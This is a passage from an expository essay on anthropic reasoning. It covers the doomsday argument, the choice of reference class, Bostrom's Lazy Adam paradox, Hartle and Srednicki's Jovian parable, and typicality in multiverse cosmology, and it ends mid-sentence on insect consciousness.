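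Bostrom's main objection is that Gott leaves out everything else we know. A conspirator who has a truck full of explosives and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not expect it to last another century just because it has stood for nearly four thousand years. Leslie's version avoids this because it starts from a prior. Gott's interval corresponds to one particular prior, used by Lacki, under which a total's probability is inversely proportional to its size. When Lacki applies SSA to this prior, the chance that the total exceeds N is the number of births so far divided by N. There is then a 2.5% chance that future births will outnumber past ones by more than 39 to 1, Gott's upper limit.

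Lacki also gives a parody in which a teacher tells a student that, since Copernicus showed we are not at the centre of things, we must not be living at the exact middle of history. With 109 billion births so far, the teacher concludes, we can be 95% confident that the number of people yet to be born is not between about 98 billion and 120 billion. It could be zero or countless trillions. If your rank is a random draw, the teacher's interval is as valid as Gott's, so an interval alone does not show that a long future is unlikely. In the Bayesian version, a long future is unlikely because each particular rank becomes less probable as the total grows.

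Another problem with Gott's method is that a visitor who arrives at an arbitrary moment is more likely to find something long-lasting. Lacki illustrates this with an alien. If it passes Earth at a random time, its chance of finding humans at all is proportional to how long humanity lasts, and this cancels the doomsday shift. If it instead searches until it finds a civilisation, it is certain to find one, and the shift remains. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, draws a similar distinction with wolves. If two packs of different sizes live in a forest and you run into a wolf, it probably belongs to the larger pack. If the forest holds only one pack, and someone has promised to show you a wolf from it, you learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing the wolf. Burock points out that the same reasoning works for balls, so the anthropic cases differ in lacking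 a known way of selecting one item. We know of no process that assigned people their birth ranks, whereas we know how the alien found us.

### Who else could you have been?

The 98% also depends on a reference class of all humans, which the evidence does not require. Suppose you compare yourself only with people who know the doomsday argument, and use these made-up numbers. If humanity ends early, 20 million people will ever hear of the argument. If humanity lasts, there is a 10% chance that people soon forget it, so that again only 20 million hear of it, and a 90% chance that teachers keep it alive and 20 billion do. An early end now gets 34%, a long history in which people forget the argument gets 65%, and a long history in which they remember it gets less than 1%. So the evidence mostly suggests that the argument will not stay popular.

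If the class instead includes all thinking beings, and 200 trillion aliens exist however long humanity lasts, your credence in the smaller total is only 9.5%. With 10<sup>20</sup> aliens it stays at 5%, because nearly 200 trillion extra humans barely change the size of the class.

The shift returns if all civilisations share the same fate. Suppose a million civilisations will either all have 200 billion members each or all have 200 trillion each. You are again 98% sure of the smaller number, but now for every civilisation in the universe. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, a forum post, similarly concludes that an observer in a civilisation with about 100 billion members so far should expect a typical civilisation not to grow much beyond 100 to 200 billion.

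| Reference class | Members if 200 billion humans | Members if 200 trillion humans | Credence in 200 billion humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 98% |
| People who know the argument | 20 million | 20 million or 20 billion | 34% |
| Humans and 200 trillion aliens | 200.2 trillion | 400 trillion | 9.5% |
| Humans and 10<sup>20</sup> aliens | About 10<sup>20</sup> | About 10<sup>20</sup> | 5% |
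| A million civilisations with one shared fate | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 98% |
| People with exactly your memories | 1 | 1 | 5% |

Some of these differences come from facts about aliens, which can reasonably affect a person's credence. But someone who is certain that 10<sup>20</sup> aliens exist can still choose to compare herself only with humans. Her credence then goes back from 5% to 98%, although she has learned nothing new.

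Olum makes the point with chimpanzees. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You are one of the humans. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, you should be 99% sure of heads, and if they aren't, you should stay at 50%. You would need to know whether chimpanzees can reason well enough to belong to that class, even though you already know that you are not one.

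*Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* notes that Bostrom called the reference class problem "still unsolved" and "a serious one for the doomsayer" in his reply to Korb and Oliver. Bostrom has compared choosing a class to choosing a Bayesian prior. Neal rejects the comparison. He argues that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while the choice of class expresses at most an ethical judgement and so should not affect what we believe about extinction.

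Neal also shows that people cannot each choose their own class. Suppose each of the first 100 billion humans has an alien companion, and the two tell each other everything they know. There are 100 billion aliens however long humanity lasts. A human who compares herself only with humans will be 98% confident of the smaller total, while her companion, who compares himself only with aliens, will stay at 5%. If both use a class that contains humans and aliens, they agree on 97%. So to choose a class, you would first have to know everyone with whom you ought to agree.

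### Lazy Adam

Bostrom devised thought experiments that challenge SSA more strongly than the doomsday argument does. In one, from *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Adam and Eve are the only people in the world, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. They have a reliable way of conceiving. Adam then rests and waits for the deer.

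Suppose the ordinary chance of such a deer is one in ten thousand, and a child would lead to ten billion people in all. If the deer comes, a random human is certain to be one of the first two. If it does not, the chance is 2 in ten billion. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the weights are 1/10,000 and about 2/10,000,000,000, so Adam should be about 500,000 to one confident that the deer will come. He could rely on this ten mornings in a row if he and Eve were prepared to have something like 10<sup>40</sup> descendants.

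In the version with coins, Adam only learned that he was the first man and revised his opinion of a chance event. Here his own decision produces the shift, as though he could make deer appear. Eve even seems able to change the past when she resolves to have a child unless the queen of spades is on top of a pack that Adam has already shuffled. Olum suggests applying the same trick to a supernova. If a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, we could commit to colonising space if it does. We should then expect that it won't explode or, if the outcome is already settled, that it didn't.

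Bostrom denies that this gives Adam psychic powers. Adam's resolution is a sign that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of rain without causing it. Someone outside the reference class who watched Adam make the resolution would still put the chance of a deer at one in ten thousand. We also know that many people lived after Adam, so we can say that if he had tried this, no deer would have come. Adam doesn't know that, so it would be reasonable, though mistaken, for him to expect a deer.

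This defence deals with causation, but Adam remains just as confident and would still put down his spear. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that a good theory should not make him sure that the deer will come. The problem is not that he might be wrong, since some people will have misleading evidence under any theory of probability. Milan Ćirković has suggested that Adam should instead expect his plan to fall through, so that he never has descendants whether or not the deer comes.

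*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* answers with a case in which no one's plan can fail. A device will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and there is no other serious threat. If 200 billion humans will ever live in that case and 200 trillion otherwise, SSA implies a 95% credence that the number will be 47.

Under SIA, Adam gives the deer its ordinary chance of one in ten thousand, just as he gave the coins theirs. Bostrom thought that what remained of the paradoxes was bad enough to require a better theory than SSA with a reference class of all observers. In his later theory, the class can vary, so Adam need not share one with his descendants. Bostrom's reason for preferring a narrower class is that the wider one gives an unbelievable answer.

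### Someone with exactly these memories

Neal avoids the random sample with a method he calls full non-indexical conditioning. "Full" means that you use everything you remember, including facts that seem irrelevant, such as the name of your kindergarten teacher. If a fact really is irrelevant, including it will not change the answer. "Non-indexical" means that you use only the fact that somebody has these memories, not the fact that they are yours.

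Neal uses an imaginary experiment to show that the details matter. You are a volunteer and don't know how many volunteers there are, but any number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. Each volunteer goes into a separate room and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that some volunteer recorded this sequence, your credence is 6.9% that there are 20 volunteers and 0.9% that there is only one. Those figures are wrong because your particular sequence should not affect your estimate.

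If you also include your age, hair colour, taste in music and other personal details, the chance that any given volunteer matches you is a tiny number ε, or ε/8 with the coin tosses. With n volunteers, the chance that at least one matches is almost exactly nε/8. The tosses now make no difference to your credence in n volunteers, which is n/210 and runs from 0.5% for one volunteer to 9.5% for 20. You would get the same answer by allowing for your own chance of being selected from a large pool.

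The method gives no doomsday shift when applied to humanity. Your memories include the early twenty-first century, so only someone born at about your place in history could have them. The probability that such a person exists is the same whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, since both histories contain the same births up to now. Your credence in the smaller total therefore stays at 5%. Similarly, Adam should go hunting because his memories do not depend on what happens after breakfast.

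The method requires no reference class, but it gives this result only if the universe is not too large. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories almost certainly exists whichever theory is true, so their existence does not favor any theory over another. Neal therefore limits his main argument to universes that probably do not contain two people with exactly the same memories. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, who defend a similar rule, face the same difficulty. Where Neal's method applies, it favors theories on which observers are common, as the presumptuous philosopher does.

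### Wales, the United States and the size of the class

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brendon Brewer, Geraint Lewis and Jesse Goodman remove that preference by multiplying Neal's probability by the chance that a random draw from the reference class would select you. They call this rule full indexical conditioning. Neal had mentioned the name in 2006, and thought the idea would require everyone to have a mystical "essence" of her own. Instead of an essence, Brewer and his colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories, but cannot predict which of the universe's N observers will run it.

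Brewer and his colleagues' method keeps the doomsday shift, because the chance of drawing you still falls as 1/N, where N now stands for the total number of humans. Your credence that there will be 200 billion humans in total therefore rises to 98%, as under SSA. They accept this and regard the shift as modest. They claim only to have solved the reference class problem, arguing that the choice of class doesn't affect the conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question.

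They illustrate the claim with Alice, who has spent her life in a prison cell. She knows from books that she was born in Wales, but has no idea how many people live there or in the United States. Before taking her birthplace into account, she considers every value of f, the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population, equally likely, so she gives probability 1/2 to Wales having more people. The probability that Alice exists is proportional to the Welsh population, and the chance of drawing her from the combined population is 1 divided by its size, so the likelihood of her evidence is proportional to f. Her new probability density is 2f. The area under it between 1/2 and 1 is 3/4, so she now gives probability 3/4 to Wales having more people.

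Suppose Alice instead imagines a draw from everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood is then the Welsh share of that population, which equals f multiplied by the share that is either Welsh or American. If her opinions about f and this second share are independent, the second has no bearing on f. The answer is still 3/4, so the choice of reference class does not matter in this example.

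The independence is essential, though. Suppose Alice learns that Wales has 3 million people, and that the United States has either 1 million or 9 million, with equal probability. If she compares herself only with the Welsh and the Americans, the likelihoods of being Welsh are 3/4 and 3/12, so she should be 75% confident that Wales is larger. If the class also includes 100 million people from other countries, the likelihoods become 3/104 and 3/112, and she should be only 52% confident. An appendix to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* adds a term for quantities that are not independent, but with that term the class can change the answer.

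The doomsday argument resembles this second example. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* compares a draw from *Homo sapiens* with a draw from the whole genus *Homo*, and finds that the likelihoods differ by a factor equal to the fraction of the genus that belongs to our species. This factor does not matter for estimating the size of the genus, but it does for estimating the size of our species. It would cancel out if other species grew in proportion to ours, but Neanderthals are extinct, so their number will stay the same however long we last. The number of aliens in the table, 10<sup>20</sup>, is also fixed. The credence is 5% with them in the class and 98% without them, yet both classes are large enough for a question about humans.

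Brewer and his colleagues also defend some odd conclusions. Someone in Alice's position who was born in Monaco should be 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the United States. The last survivor of a catastrophe, who knows that nobody will come after her, should take this as evidence that few people came before. Their defense is that any method of inference sometimes gives a false conclusion when the data are unusual, and that in practice a survivor would have far better evidence about the past. Both points are true, but we have no records of the future, so the 1/N factor has much more influence on what we believe about it.

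### From noonday to solipsism

Brewer and his colleagues remark that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large proportion of conscious beings, and that solipsism, the view that only you are conscious, fits the evidence best. Lacki disagrees that the evidence would be weak. The chance that a random person would be you is 1 if solipsism is true, but at most about 1 in 100 billion if other people are real. Under SSA, a prior of one in a billion for solipsism therefore rises to about 99%.

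The problem is worse if you treat yourself as a random observer-moment. If people have lived ten years on average over history and each moment lasts 100 seconds, there have been about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> human moments. The argument then favours the hypothesis that only your present moment exists over the hypothesis that they all do by that factor. Lacki concludes that something is wrong with penalising theories for containing many distinguishable observers, because he sees no way to apply the penalty to future people while exempting the people around us.

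Lacki's own analysis suggests how a doomsayer can reject solipsism and keep the shift. Solipsism has about 100 billion versions, one for each person who might be the only conscious one. If each version gets an equal share of the prior, your experience rules out all of them except yours. That reduces solipsism's probability by a factor of 100 billion, which cancels its gain and leaves it at one in a billion. Solipsism reaches 99% only if the original hypothesis singled you out. The same division doesn't weaken the doomsday argument, because every version of the short history includes a person at rank 100 billion. Lacki concedes this when he combines SSA with this kind of division.

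He rejects that combination for other reasons and proposes what he calls weighted fine-graining. It works in four steps.

1. Divide each theory into detailed histories that specify who observes what.
2. For every place in a history that you might occupy, write down the credence you would give that history if you were sure you were there.
3. Give the places equal weights to begin with, and use the weighted average of these credences as your actual credence.
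4. When you learn something about your place, change the weights, and work out the average again.

In the doomsday case, the long history starts with 200 trillion possible places, each with a credence of 95%. When you learn your rank, the credences and weights of all the other places fall to zero. The one place left has all the weight and a credence of 95%, so the long history keeps its 95%. The short history keeps its 5% in the same way. Under SSA, the long history would have lost nearly all its credence when you ruled out the other places.

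Lacki also argues that your birth rank should not count as a random draw, because you could not have been born in the Stone Age or in an interstellar empire with your memories of the twenty-first century. Under any realistic theory of history, a person like you would have about your rank, whether human history is long or short.

The method has the same weakness as SSA with the narrowest class. Someone who does not know her rank and gives the smaller total a 5% probability has a 95% chance of finding that her rank is above 200 billion, which would rule that total out. If her rank is lower, she will stay at 5%. She can therefore expect her credence in the smaller total to average about 0.25% after she looks, so it should not be 5% now. Lacki acknowledges that his method is not strictly Bayesian. He can add that nobody is really in her position, because people remember enough to know roughly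 when they live.

That reply does not cover every case. In a variant of Sleeping Beauty that Lacki considers, the short experiment has one awakening, equally likely to be on Monday or Tuesday, and the long experiment has an awakening on each day. Beauty begins with a credence of 1/2 in each experiment. If she learns that it is Monday, she loses half of her credence in the short experiment and, before rescaling, none of her credence in the long one, so her credence in the long experiment rises to 2/3. The same would happen if she learned that it was Tuesday. Lacki finds a change to the priors that prevents this, but has no general justification for it. He thinks the variant matches real questions about life elsewhere, such as whether intelligent beings also live around red dwarf stars, when we start with no knowledge of which environments can support them.

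## Humans and Jovians: comparing ourselves with observers of another kind

The doomsday argument concerns how many more humans there will be, given that other humans already exist. The question changes if the others are a different kind of being and may not exist at all. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki describe such a case in *Are We Typical?* (2007). One theory of how intelligent life develops predicts that intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another predicts that none do. Jupiter is much larger than Earth, so if the first theory is true, Jovians greatly outnumber humans. Should we reject that theory, without looking at Jupiter, because it would make humans an unusual kind of intelligent being?

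Hartle and Srednicki think this would be absurd. Most of their critics agree, but blame a different step in the reasoning.

### Whether to count the Jovians

Let H be the number of humans alive today, which we can find by counting, and J the number of Jovians, which nobody has observed. A theory T gives a probability to every combination of the two numbers. Hartle and Srednicki calculate the likelihood of our evidence by adding up the combinations that have the right number of humans:

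Σ<sub>J</sub> P(H, J | T).

The number of Jovians drops out of this sum, because we have no data about it. The calculation they reject multiplies each term by the human share of the population:

Σ<sub>J</sub> P(H, J | T) × H/(H + J).

The extra factor is the probability that a being drawn at random from the two planets would be human. Suppose the two theories start out equally likely and predict the number of humans equally well, and the Jovian theory predicts 1,000 Jovians for every human. Including the factor lowers the probability of the Jovian theory from 50% to about 0.1%.

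Hartle and Srednicki accept that the factor would be right if somebody had picked one intelligent being from the solar system, with an equal chance for each, and found that it was human. But nobody did this. Beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted how many of them there were. Calculating as though a physical process had selected us, with no evidence of such a process, is what Hartle and Srednicki call the selection fallacy. (The clones who bet on their room numbers were a reply to this charge.)

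Hartle and Srednicki add that they are both human. If each had to apply the factor, it would count twice in their joint evidence, and the Jovian theory's likelihood in the example would be divided by about a million. That is clearly wrong, because whether one of them is human is not independent of whether the other is. But a defender of random sampling can agree. If Srednicki treats himself as a random draw and finds that he is human, he should expect his co-author to be human whichever theory is true, so the factor applies only once.

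By "we", Hartle and Srednicki mean the whole system through which humans gather and use information, not individual people. By "our data" they mean everything in that system's records, down to the descriptions of leaves. The only other observers who matter are those with exactly the same data, which Jovians would not have. The choice between counting individuals and counting civilisations also matters to someone who accepts the factor. Vilenkin's original principle of mediocrity treated our civilisation, not each person, as a random pick. With one civilisation on each planet, the factor is 1/2, and the probability of the Jovian theory drops only from 50% to 33%.

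Whether we should expect Jovians also depends on what we assume is typical. In 1698 Christiaan Huygens argued that the Earth is a planet like the others, so the others probably have inhabitants too. We should expect Jovians if the Earth is a typical planet, but not if humans are typical intelligent beings. Hartle and Srednicki allow people to build either preference into their priors, provided they say so, but regard it as a personal taste that no data support.

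### Learning that you are human

Garriga and Vilenkin reply in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* that a higher prior can make up for a theory's lower likelihood. They imagine an observer, K, who knows only that he is an intelligent being in the solar system, and they adopt SIA for the sake of argument. With 1,000 Jovians per human, K's existence multiplies the odds of the Jovian theory against its rival by 1,001, so his credence in it rises from 50% to 99.9%. Then he looks out of the window and sees the Earth. He had a 1/1,001 chance of seeing it if there are Jovians and was certain to see it if there are none, so his credence returns to 50%.

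This removes the absurd conclusion while keeping Jovians in the reference class. It works the way SIA does against the doomsday argument and has the same drawback, since K should be almost certain that the Jovians exist until he looks out of the window. Garriga and Vilenkin call the validity of SIA peripheral to their paper. That is hard to accept here, because without SIA their K's credence would end up at 0.1%.

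Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, excludes Jovians from our reference class. He argues that the class should contain precisely the observers you could be, given your background information. He finds Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal class too narrow because it contains only observers with identical information. For example, the hundred prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon have different memories, but a prisoner can still give each cell a probability of 1/100 if she can't work out from her memories which cell is hers. By contrast, we know from our background information that we are humans on Earth. We could not be Jovians, so being human leaves the odds between the two theories unchanged.

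A critic could ask what we should have believed before taking our humanity into account. Friederich agrees that we can try to set a piece of information aside to assess its effect, but he doubts that anyone can do it here. It is unclear whether the remaining information would include results from particle accelerators that humans built, and some of those results might affect who else we could be. It is also unclear how likely Jovians would seem to a mind that knew so little. He concludes that there is no strong case against the Jovians, which is weaker than claiming that their number is irrelevant.

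Azhar and colleagues also call the parable's conclusion absurd. They say it comes from assuming we are typical of almost any group, and that by the same reasoning we should expect to be single-celled organisms, since most living things are. Their own indifference principle compares only people in the same subjective state. They add that Bayes' rule needs new information, and that comparing two theories from scratch is just a matter of choosing priors.

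They then change the parable so that both conditions hold. Everyone lives on Earth, but some people may carry a "jovian" gene that has no effect they can notice. On one theory, 100 billion people carry it and 100 million do not. On the other, there are only 100 million people and none carries it. Nobody has counted the population, and no test detects the gene.

You catch jovian flu, which normally causes a painful rash for two weeks. An untested antibiotic should cure carriers in three days but give everyone else a rash for a month. Your doctor strongly favours a theory on which the odds that you are a carrier are 1,000 to 1, over a rival theory on which there are no carriers. He prescribes the antibiotic, and you have a rash for a month. The probability of this was 1/1,001 under the theory he favoured and 1 under its rival. If he was 99% confident in his theory before, he should now be 9%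 confident.

The example shows that a person's untypical condition can count heavily against a theory. Doctors reason this way. Azhar and colleagues cite a statistics guide for clinicians that describes a study in which 27% of patients who received hearts from donors over 35 died of cardiac causes within five years. The guide advises using that figure for the next patient.

But Hartle and Srednicki could accept the doctor's calculation. You have memories that probably nobody else on Earth shares, so a theory on which 1,000 people in every 1,001 carry the gene gives the one person with your history a 1/1,001 chance of lacking it. The two sides disagree when the universe is large enough to contain many patients with exactly your history, some with the gene and some without. Then, on either theory, a patient with your history and a month-long rash almost certainly exists somewhere.

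### A universe of red and blue cycles

Hartle and Srednicki illustrate this difference with a toy model. A universe goes through a series of cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. The colours might stand for two temperatures of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the hot early universe. Each cycle has a chance *p* of containing an observer, whatever its colour. You observe that your cycle is red.

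On their view, all you know for certain is that at least one red cycle contains an observer. If a theory predicts R red cycles, the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − *p*)<sup>R</sup>, so the likelihood is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>R</sup>.

Suppose *p* is 0.001 and there are 1,000 cycles. On theory A all of them are red, and on theory B only ten are red. The likelihoods are 63.2% for A and 1.0% for B, so if the theories were equally likely beforehand, your credence in A should now be 98%.

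If both theories have 1,000 times as many cycles of each colour, theory A has a million red cycles and theory B has 10,000 red and 990,000 blue. Theory B's cycles contain on average about ten observers who see red and 990 who see blue. The chance that somebody sees red is practically 1 under theory A and 99.995% under theory B, so your credence in A stays at 50%. Someone who instead treats herself as a typical observer multiplies the chance that any observers exist by the share of cycles that are red. She then favours theory A by 100 to 1, whether there are 1,000 cycles or a million.

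| Universe and rule | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cycles, at least one observer sees red | 63.2% | 1.0% | 98% |
| 1,000 cycles, you are a typical observer | 63.2% | 0.63% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 cycles, at least one observer sees red | 100% | 99.995% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 cycles, you are a typical observer | 100% | 1% | 99% |

The two rules nearly agree when observers are so rare that there is probably at most one. Hartle and Srednicki point out that the "at least one" rule then gives the same answer as if you were the only observer and did not know which cycle you were in. Sholey (2025), in *Empirical Confirmation in Multiverse Cosmology*, makes a similar point about the dungeon. A lone prisoner who did not know which of the hundred cells he was in should still be 90% confident that his cell is blue, even though there are no other prisoners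 to compare himself with. Sholey takes this as a sign that SSA is really an indifference principle applied to places.

Hartle and Srednicki accept the 50% in the case of the larger universe. They hold that if two theories both make it certain that our data exist somewhere, we cannot use those data to distinguish between them, however many copies of the data each theory predicts. Sholey would also test theories of many universes using only the fact that somebody makes a given observation, without assuming anything about typicality.

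Azhar and colleagues call this the Principle of Required Certainty, and object that scientists never restrict themselves to what is certain. They apply the principle to a textbook problem. One urn holds two white balls and eight black, and another holds eight white and two black. Someone chooses an urn at random and draws a white ball. Ordinarily, you would conclude that the probability it came from the first urn is now 1/5. If you could use only the certain fact that the urn contains a white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2, because you already knew that both urns contain white balls. Hartle and Srednicki can reply that this ball came from a real draw, which they say is missing in cosmology.

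The 50% also has the problem that the narrowest reference class had in God's Coin Toss. Seeing blue would refute theory A, so if you might have seen blue, seeing red should be evidence for A. Hartle and Srednicki could avoid this by denying that you have any probability of seeing blue before you look. But then a theory on which 99% of observers see blue would make no prediction about what you will see.

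### Page's thirteen eighths

The physicist Don Page, who wrote *Typicality Defended*, objects that the "at least one" likelihoods are not probabilities for what an observer will see. *Typicality Derived* (Page 2008) imagines two copies of an experimenter, too far apart ever to communicate, who each toss two fair coins and count the heads. Neither can tell which copy he is. The chance that at least one of them gets no heads is 1 − (3/4)<sup>2</sup>, or 7/16. The chance is 3/4 that at least one gets exactly one head, and 7/16 that at least one gets two heads. These add up to 13/8, which is more than 1, because the two copies can get different results.

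Page requires that the possible observations be fixed before anyone looks, that each complete observation pick out exactly one of them, and that their probabilities add up to 1. He meets the last requirement by averaging the probability of each result over all the copies, which gives the familiar 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the larger universe of theory B, the probabilities that at least one observer sees red and that at least one sees blue add up to almost 2, whereas averaging over observers gives 1% for red and 99% for blue.

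Page also points out that an experimenter can confirm the claim that somebody got exactly one head by getting exactly one himself, but can never refute it. If he gets two heads, the other copy may still have got one. Page thinks it is inappropriate to use the probability of such a claim as a likelihood.

In an example adapted from the physicists Bousso, Freivogel and Yang, a billion distant observers each toss twenty coins. If the coins are fair, each observer has less than a one in a million chance of getting twenty tails, but at least one of them almost certainly will. Under the "at least one" rule, an observer who gets twenty tails therefore has no evidence that her coins are unfair. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang complain that under this rule nobody could reject a theory without first knowing how many other laboratories exist.

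Page concluded that quantum theory needs changing because the Born rule, which turns a quantum state into probabilities, does not supply normalised probabilities for observers who have copies. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, answer that the rule works for third-person probabilities, such as the chance that a universe contains an observation of red, but that predicting what we will see requires a further assumption about which observer we are. Averaging over all observers is one such assumption.

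This answer limits what Page's argument can prove. The probabilities of red and blue must add up to 1, but they do so however an observer divides her credence among the cycles. If she is certain that she is in a red cycle, for example, the probabilities are 100% and 0%. So normalisation rules out the "at least one" likelihoods as predictions of what she will see, but it doesn't settle whether she is typical.

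### Typicality as a hypothesis to test

By this time Srednicki and Hartle accepted that the "at least one" rule cannot discriminate between theories in a very large universe. They proposed to make the missing assumption explicit as a list of weights. If our data occur at N places, the list gives the probability that we are at each of them, and the weights add up to 1. They call this list a xerographic distribution (xerography is photocopying). We are typical if every weight is 1/N and atypical otherwise. The weights can also cover a wider class, such as everyone who observes any colour.

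A theory T together with a xerographic distribution ξ makes what they call a framework, and Bayes' rule then applies to whole frameworks:

credence in (T, ξ) ∝ P(T) × P(ξ) × P(our data | T, ξ).

They argue that no assumption, including typicality, should have a prior of 1, because science must allow that any assumption may be wrong. In the universe with a million cycles, we might be typical of all observers or typical only of those who see red. Giving the four resulting frameworks equal priors produces these figures.

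| Theory | We are typical of | Likelihood of seeing red | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All observers | 1 | 33% |
| A | Observers who see red | 1 | 33% |
| B | All observers | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| B | Observers who see red | 0.99995 | 33% |

Theory B now has a credence of about 34%, compared with 1% if we were certain of being typical of all observers. Its credence is higher because someone who assumes she is among those who see red will trivially expect to see red.

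Azhar (2015), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, examined this competition in a version where different regions have different chances of containing observers. For any one theory, the assumption that we are typical of those who share our data gave higher likelihoods than the alternatives. But a better theory combined with an assumption of atypicality can have a higher likelihood than a worse theory combined with typicality. For instance, if we assume that we are somewhere in the first 500 cycles of the 1,000-cycle universe, the likelihood of seeing red under theory A is 39%, compared with 1.0% under theory B with typicality among those who see red. Azhar concluded that we should find the best framework and infer from it how typical we are. The following year, *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* warned that this approach leaves theories severely under-determined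 by the data, since quite different frameworks can account for the data equally well.

In the 2026 paper, Azhar and colleagues warn that anyone free to assume she is atypical can rescue almost any theory, and they apply this warning to xerographic distributions. Someone who wants a theory to predict a cosmic background temperature of 5 kelvin, nearly twice the observed value, with everything else as we see it, can choose a xerographic distribution that puts us in one of the rare places where this happens. They add that nobody reasons this way about laboratory experiments, where a very improbable result counts against a theory.

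Srednicki and Hartle agree that every laboratory analysis assumes some kind of typicality, and say they are only making the assumption explicit. Their defence is that frameworks have to predict new data. Suppose many identical laboratories measure a constant of nature, and a few of them get an average far from the true value by bad luck. An experimenter who assumes her laboratory is typical predicts that the next measurement will agree with the earlier ones. If it does, both her value for the constant and her assumption of typicality gain support. Testing against new data gives some protection against a xerographic distribution invented to explain away a surprising result, since its inventor may need a new one after the next surprise.

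Friederich denies that typicality can be tested at all. A coin has some bias, and tosses are evidence about it. He sees no comparable fact that would make one xerographic distribution true, apart from the trivial fact that each observer is herself. He also objects that, on Srednicki and Hartle's scheme, a prisoner in the dungeon who learns that her cell is blue would still give some credence to the distribution that assigns a 10% probability to her being in a red cell. He would instead change the distribution itself, raising the probability of each blue cell from 1/100 to 1/90 and lowering that of each red cell to zero. This second objection is weaker, because a hypothesis about what to expect before looking need not be rejected after looking, just as a toss of heads doesn't refute the hypothesis that a coin is fair.

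If several distributions seem plausible at the start, Friederich suggests combining them into one weighted average. This also shows the problem with choosing a distribution freely. Suppose someone tosses a coin twenty times and gets twenty heads. She could save the hypothesis that the coin is fair by assuming that she was bound to be the person who gets twenty heads. But before the first toss, she had no more reason to assume this than to assume that she was bound to get any of the other 1,048,575 possible sequences. If she divides her prior equally among all the sequences, this assumption has a prior of less than one in a million, so it is as improbable as getting twenty heads with a fair coin, which is the improbability she was trying to avoid.

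So Azhar and colleagues' objection applies to a distribution chosen after the data, or favoured beforehand for no reason. A critic of typicality could agree to divide the prior in advance and still ask how. In the larger universe of theory B, she might give each cycle an equal share, which makes the likelihood of seeing red 1/100. Or she might give equal shares to "we are among those who see red" and "we are among those who see blue", which makes it 1/2. Since every observer sees red if theory A is true, seeing red favours A by 100 to 1 under the first division and by 2 to 1 under the second. An observer who sees one colour once cannot check which division is fair.

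## Whales, insects and the weight of an experience

Jovians are hypothetical, but insects exist, perhaps a billion of them for every person. If insects have experiences, nearly all the experiences on Earth are theirs, so having a human one is unusual, which it wouldn't be if only humans had experiences. Under SSA, with every conscious being in the reference class, your being human therefore favours the hypothesis that only humans are conscious by about a billion to one. Someone who began 99% sure that insects are conscious should end up giving it a probability of about one in ten million.

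Whether bees feel pain is a hard question in biology, but that would let an entomologist answer it from the fact that she is not a bee, without doing any experiments.

### Who can ask the question

However, if the reference class contains only beings who can ask why they are human, it excludes insects, so it has the same members whether or not insects are conscious. Being human is then equally likely on both hypotheses, and the person who started at 99% stays there. SIA and Neal's method also give 99%, because whether insects are conscious affects neither the number of people in your state nor the chance that someone with your memories exists.

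Bostrom's dungeon gives a reason to prefer the narrower class. Reasoning as a random prisoner worked well there because ninety prisoners won for every ten who lost. Now suppose that everyone who thinks of the insect argument bets that insects feel nothing. If insects are conscious, all these people lose, and no insects win, because no insect placed a bet. The narrower class also escapes the incoherence of the narrowest class in God's Coin Toss. There, a person could be unsure of her room number and then discover it, but nobody can wonder whether she is able to wonder and find out that she isn't. The restriction doesn't help with the doomsday argument or the Jovians, since future people and Jovians could ask the question too.

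Brewer, Lewis and Goodman would reject the restriction, because full indexical conditioning needs a class that covers everything the question is about. If the question is which animals are conscious, the class has to include every conscious animal. This is why solipsism fits best. They call solipsism the "maximum likelihood estimate", which does not take its prior into account.

They also call the evidence weak, but it is weak only for some priors. Someone who starts out thinking every possible human share of conscious beings is equally likely moves from 50% to 75% confidence that humans are the majority, just as Alice did with Wales. For someone comparing "all conscious beings are human" with "one in a billion is", the evidence favors the first by a factor of a billion.

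*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* concludes that reference classes need not involve consciousness, and it does not recommend solipsism. Data about one rock can tell us about rocks in general, so astronomers can reason about life elsewhere without first deciding whether dogs, ants, language models or aliens are conscious.

But if a class of rocks is acceptable, so is a class of all animals, conscious or not, and with that class the evidence for solipsism disappears. Suppose we draw one animal at random from a group of one human and a billion insects. If the insects are conscious, the animal we draw is certain to be conscious and has about a one in a billion chance of being the human. If they aren't, it has about a one in a billion chance of being conscious, and a conscious animal is certain to be the human. We are therefore equally likely to draw a conscious human in both cases.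 This class is large enough for the question, yet it gives a different answer from a class of only conscious beings.

### A body full of minds

Limiting the class to beings who can ask the question works for insects because insects are silent on the matter. It would not work for beings who ask the question whenever you do. Builes and Hare (2023), in *Why Aren't I Part of a Whale?*, show that three respectable philosophical views together imply that your body contains an enormous number of them:

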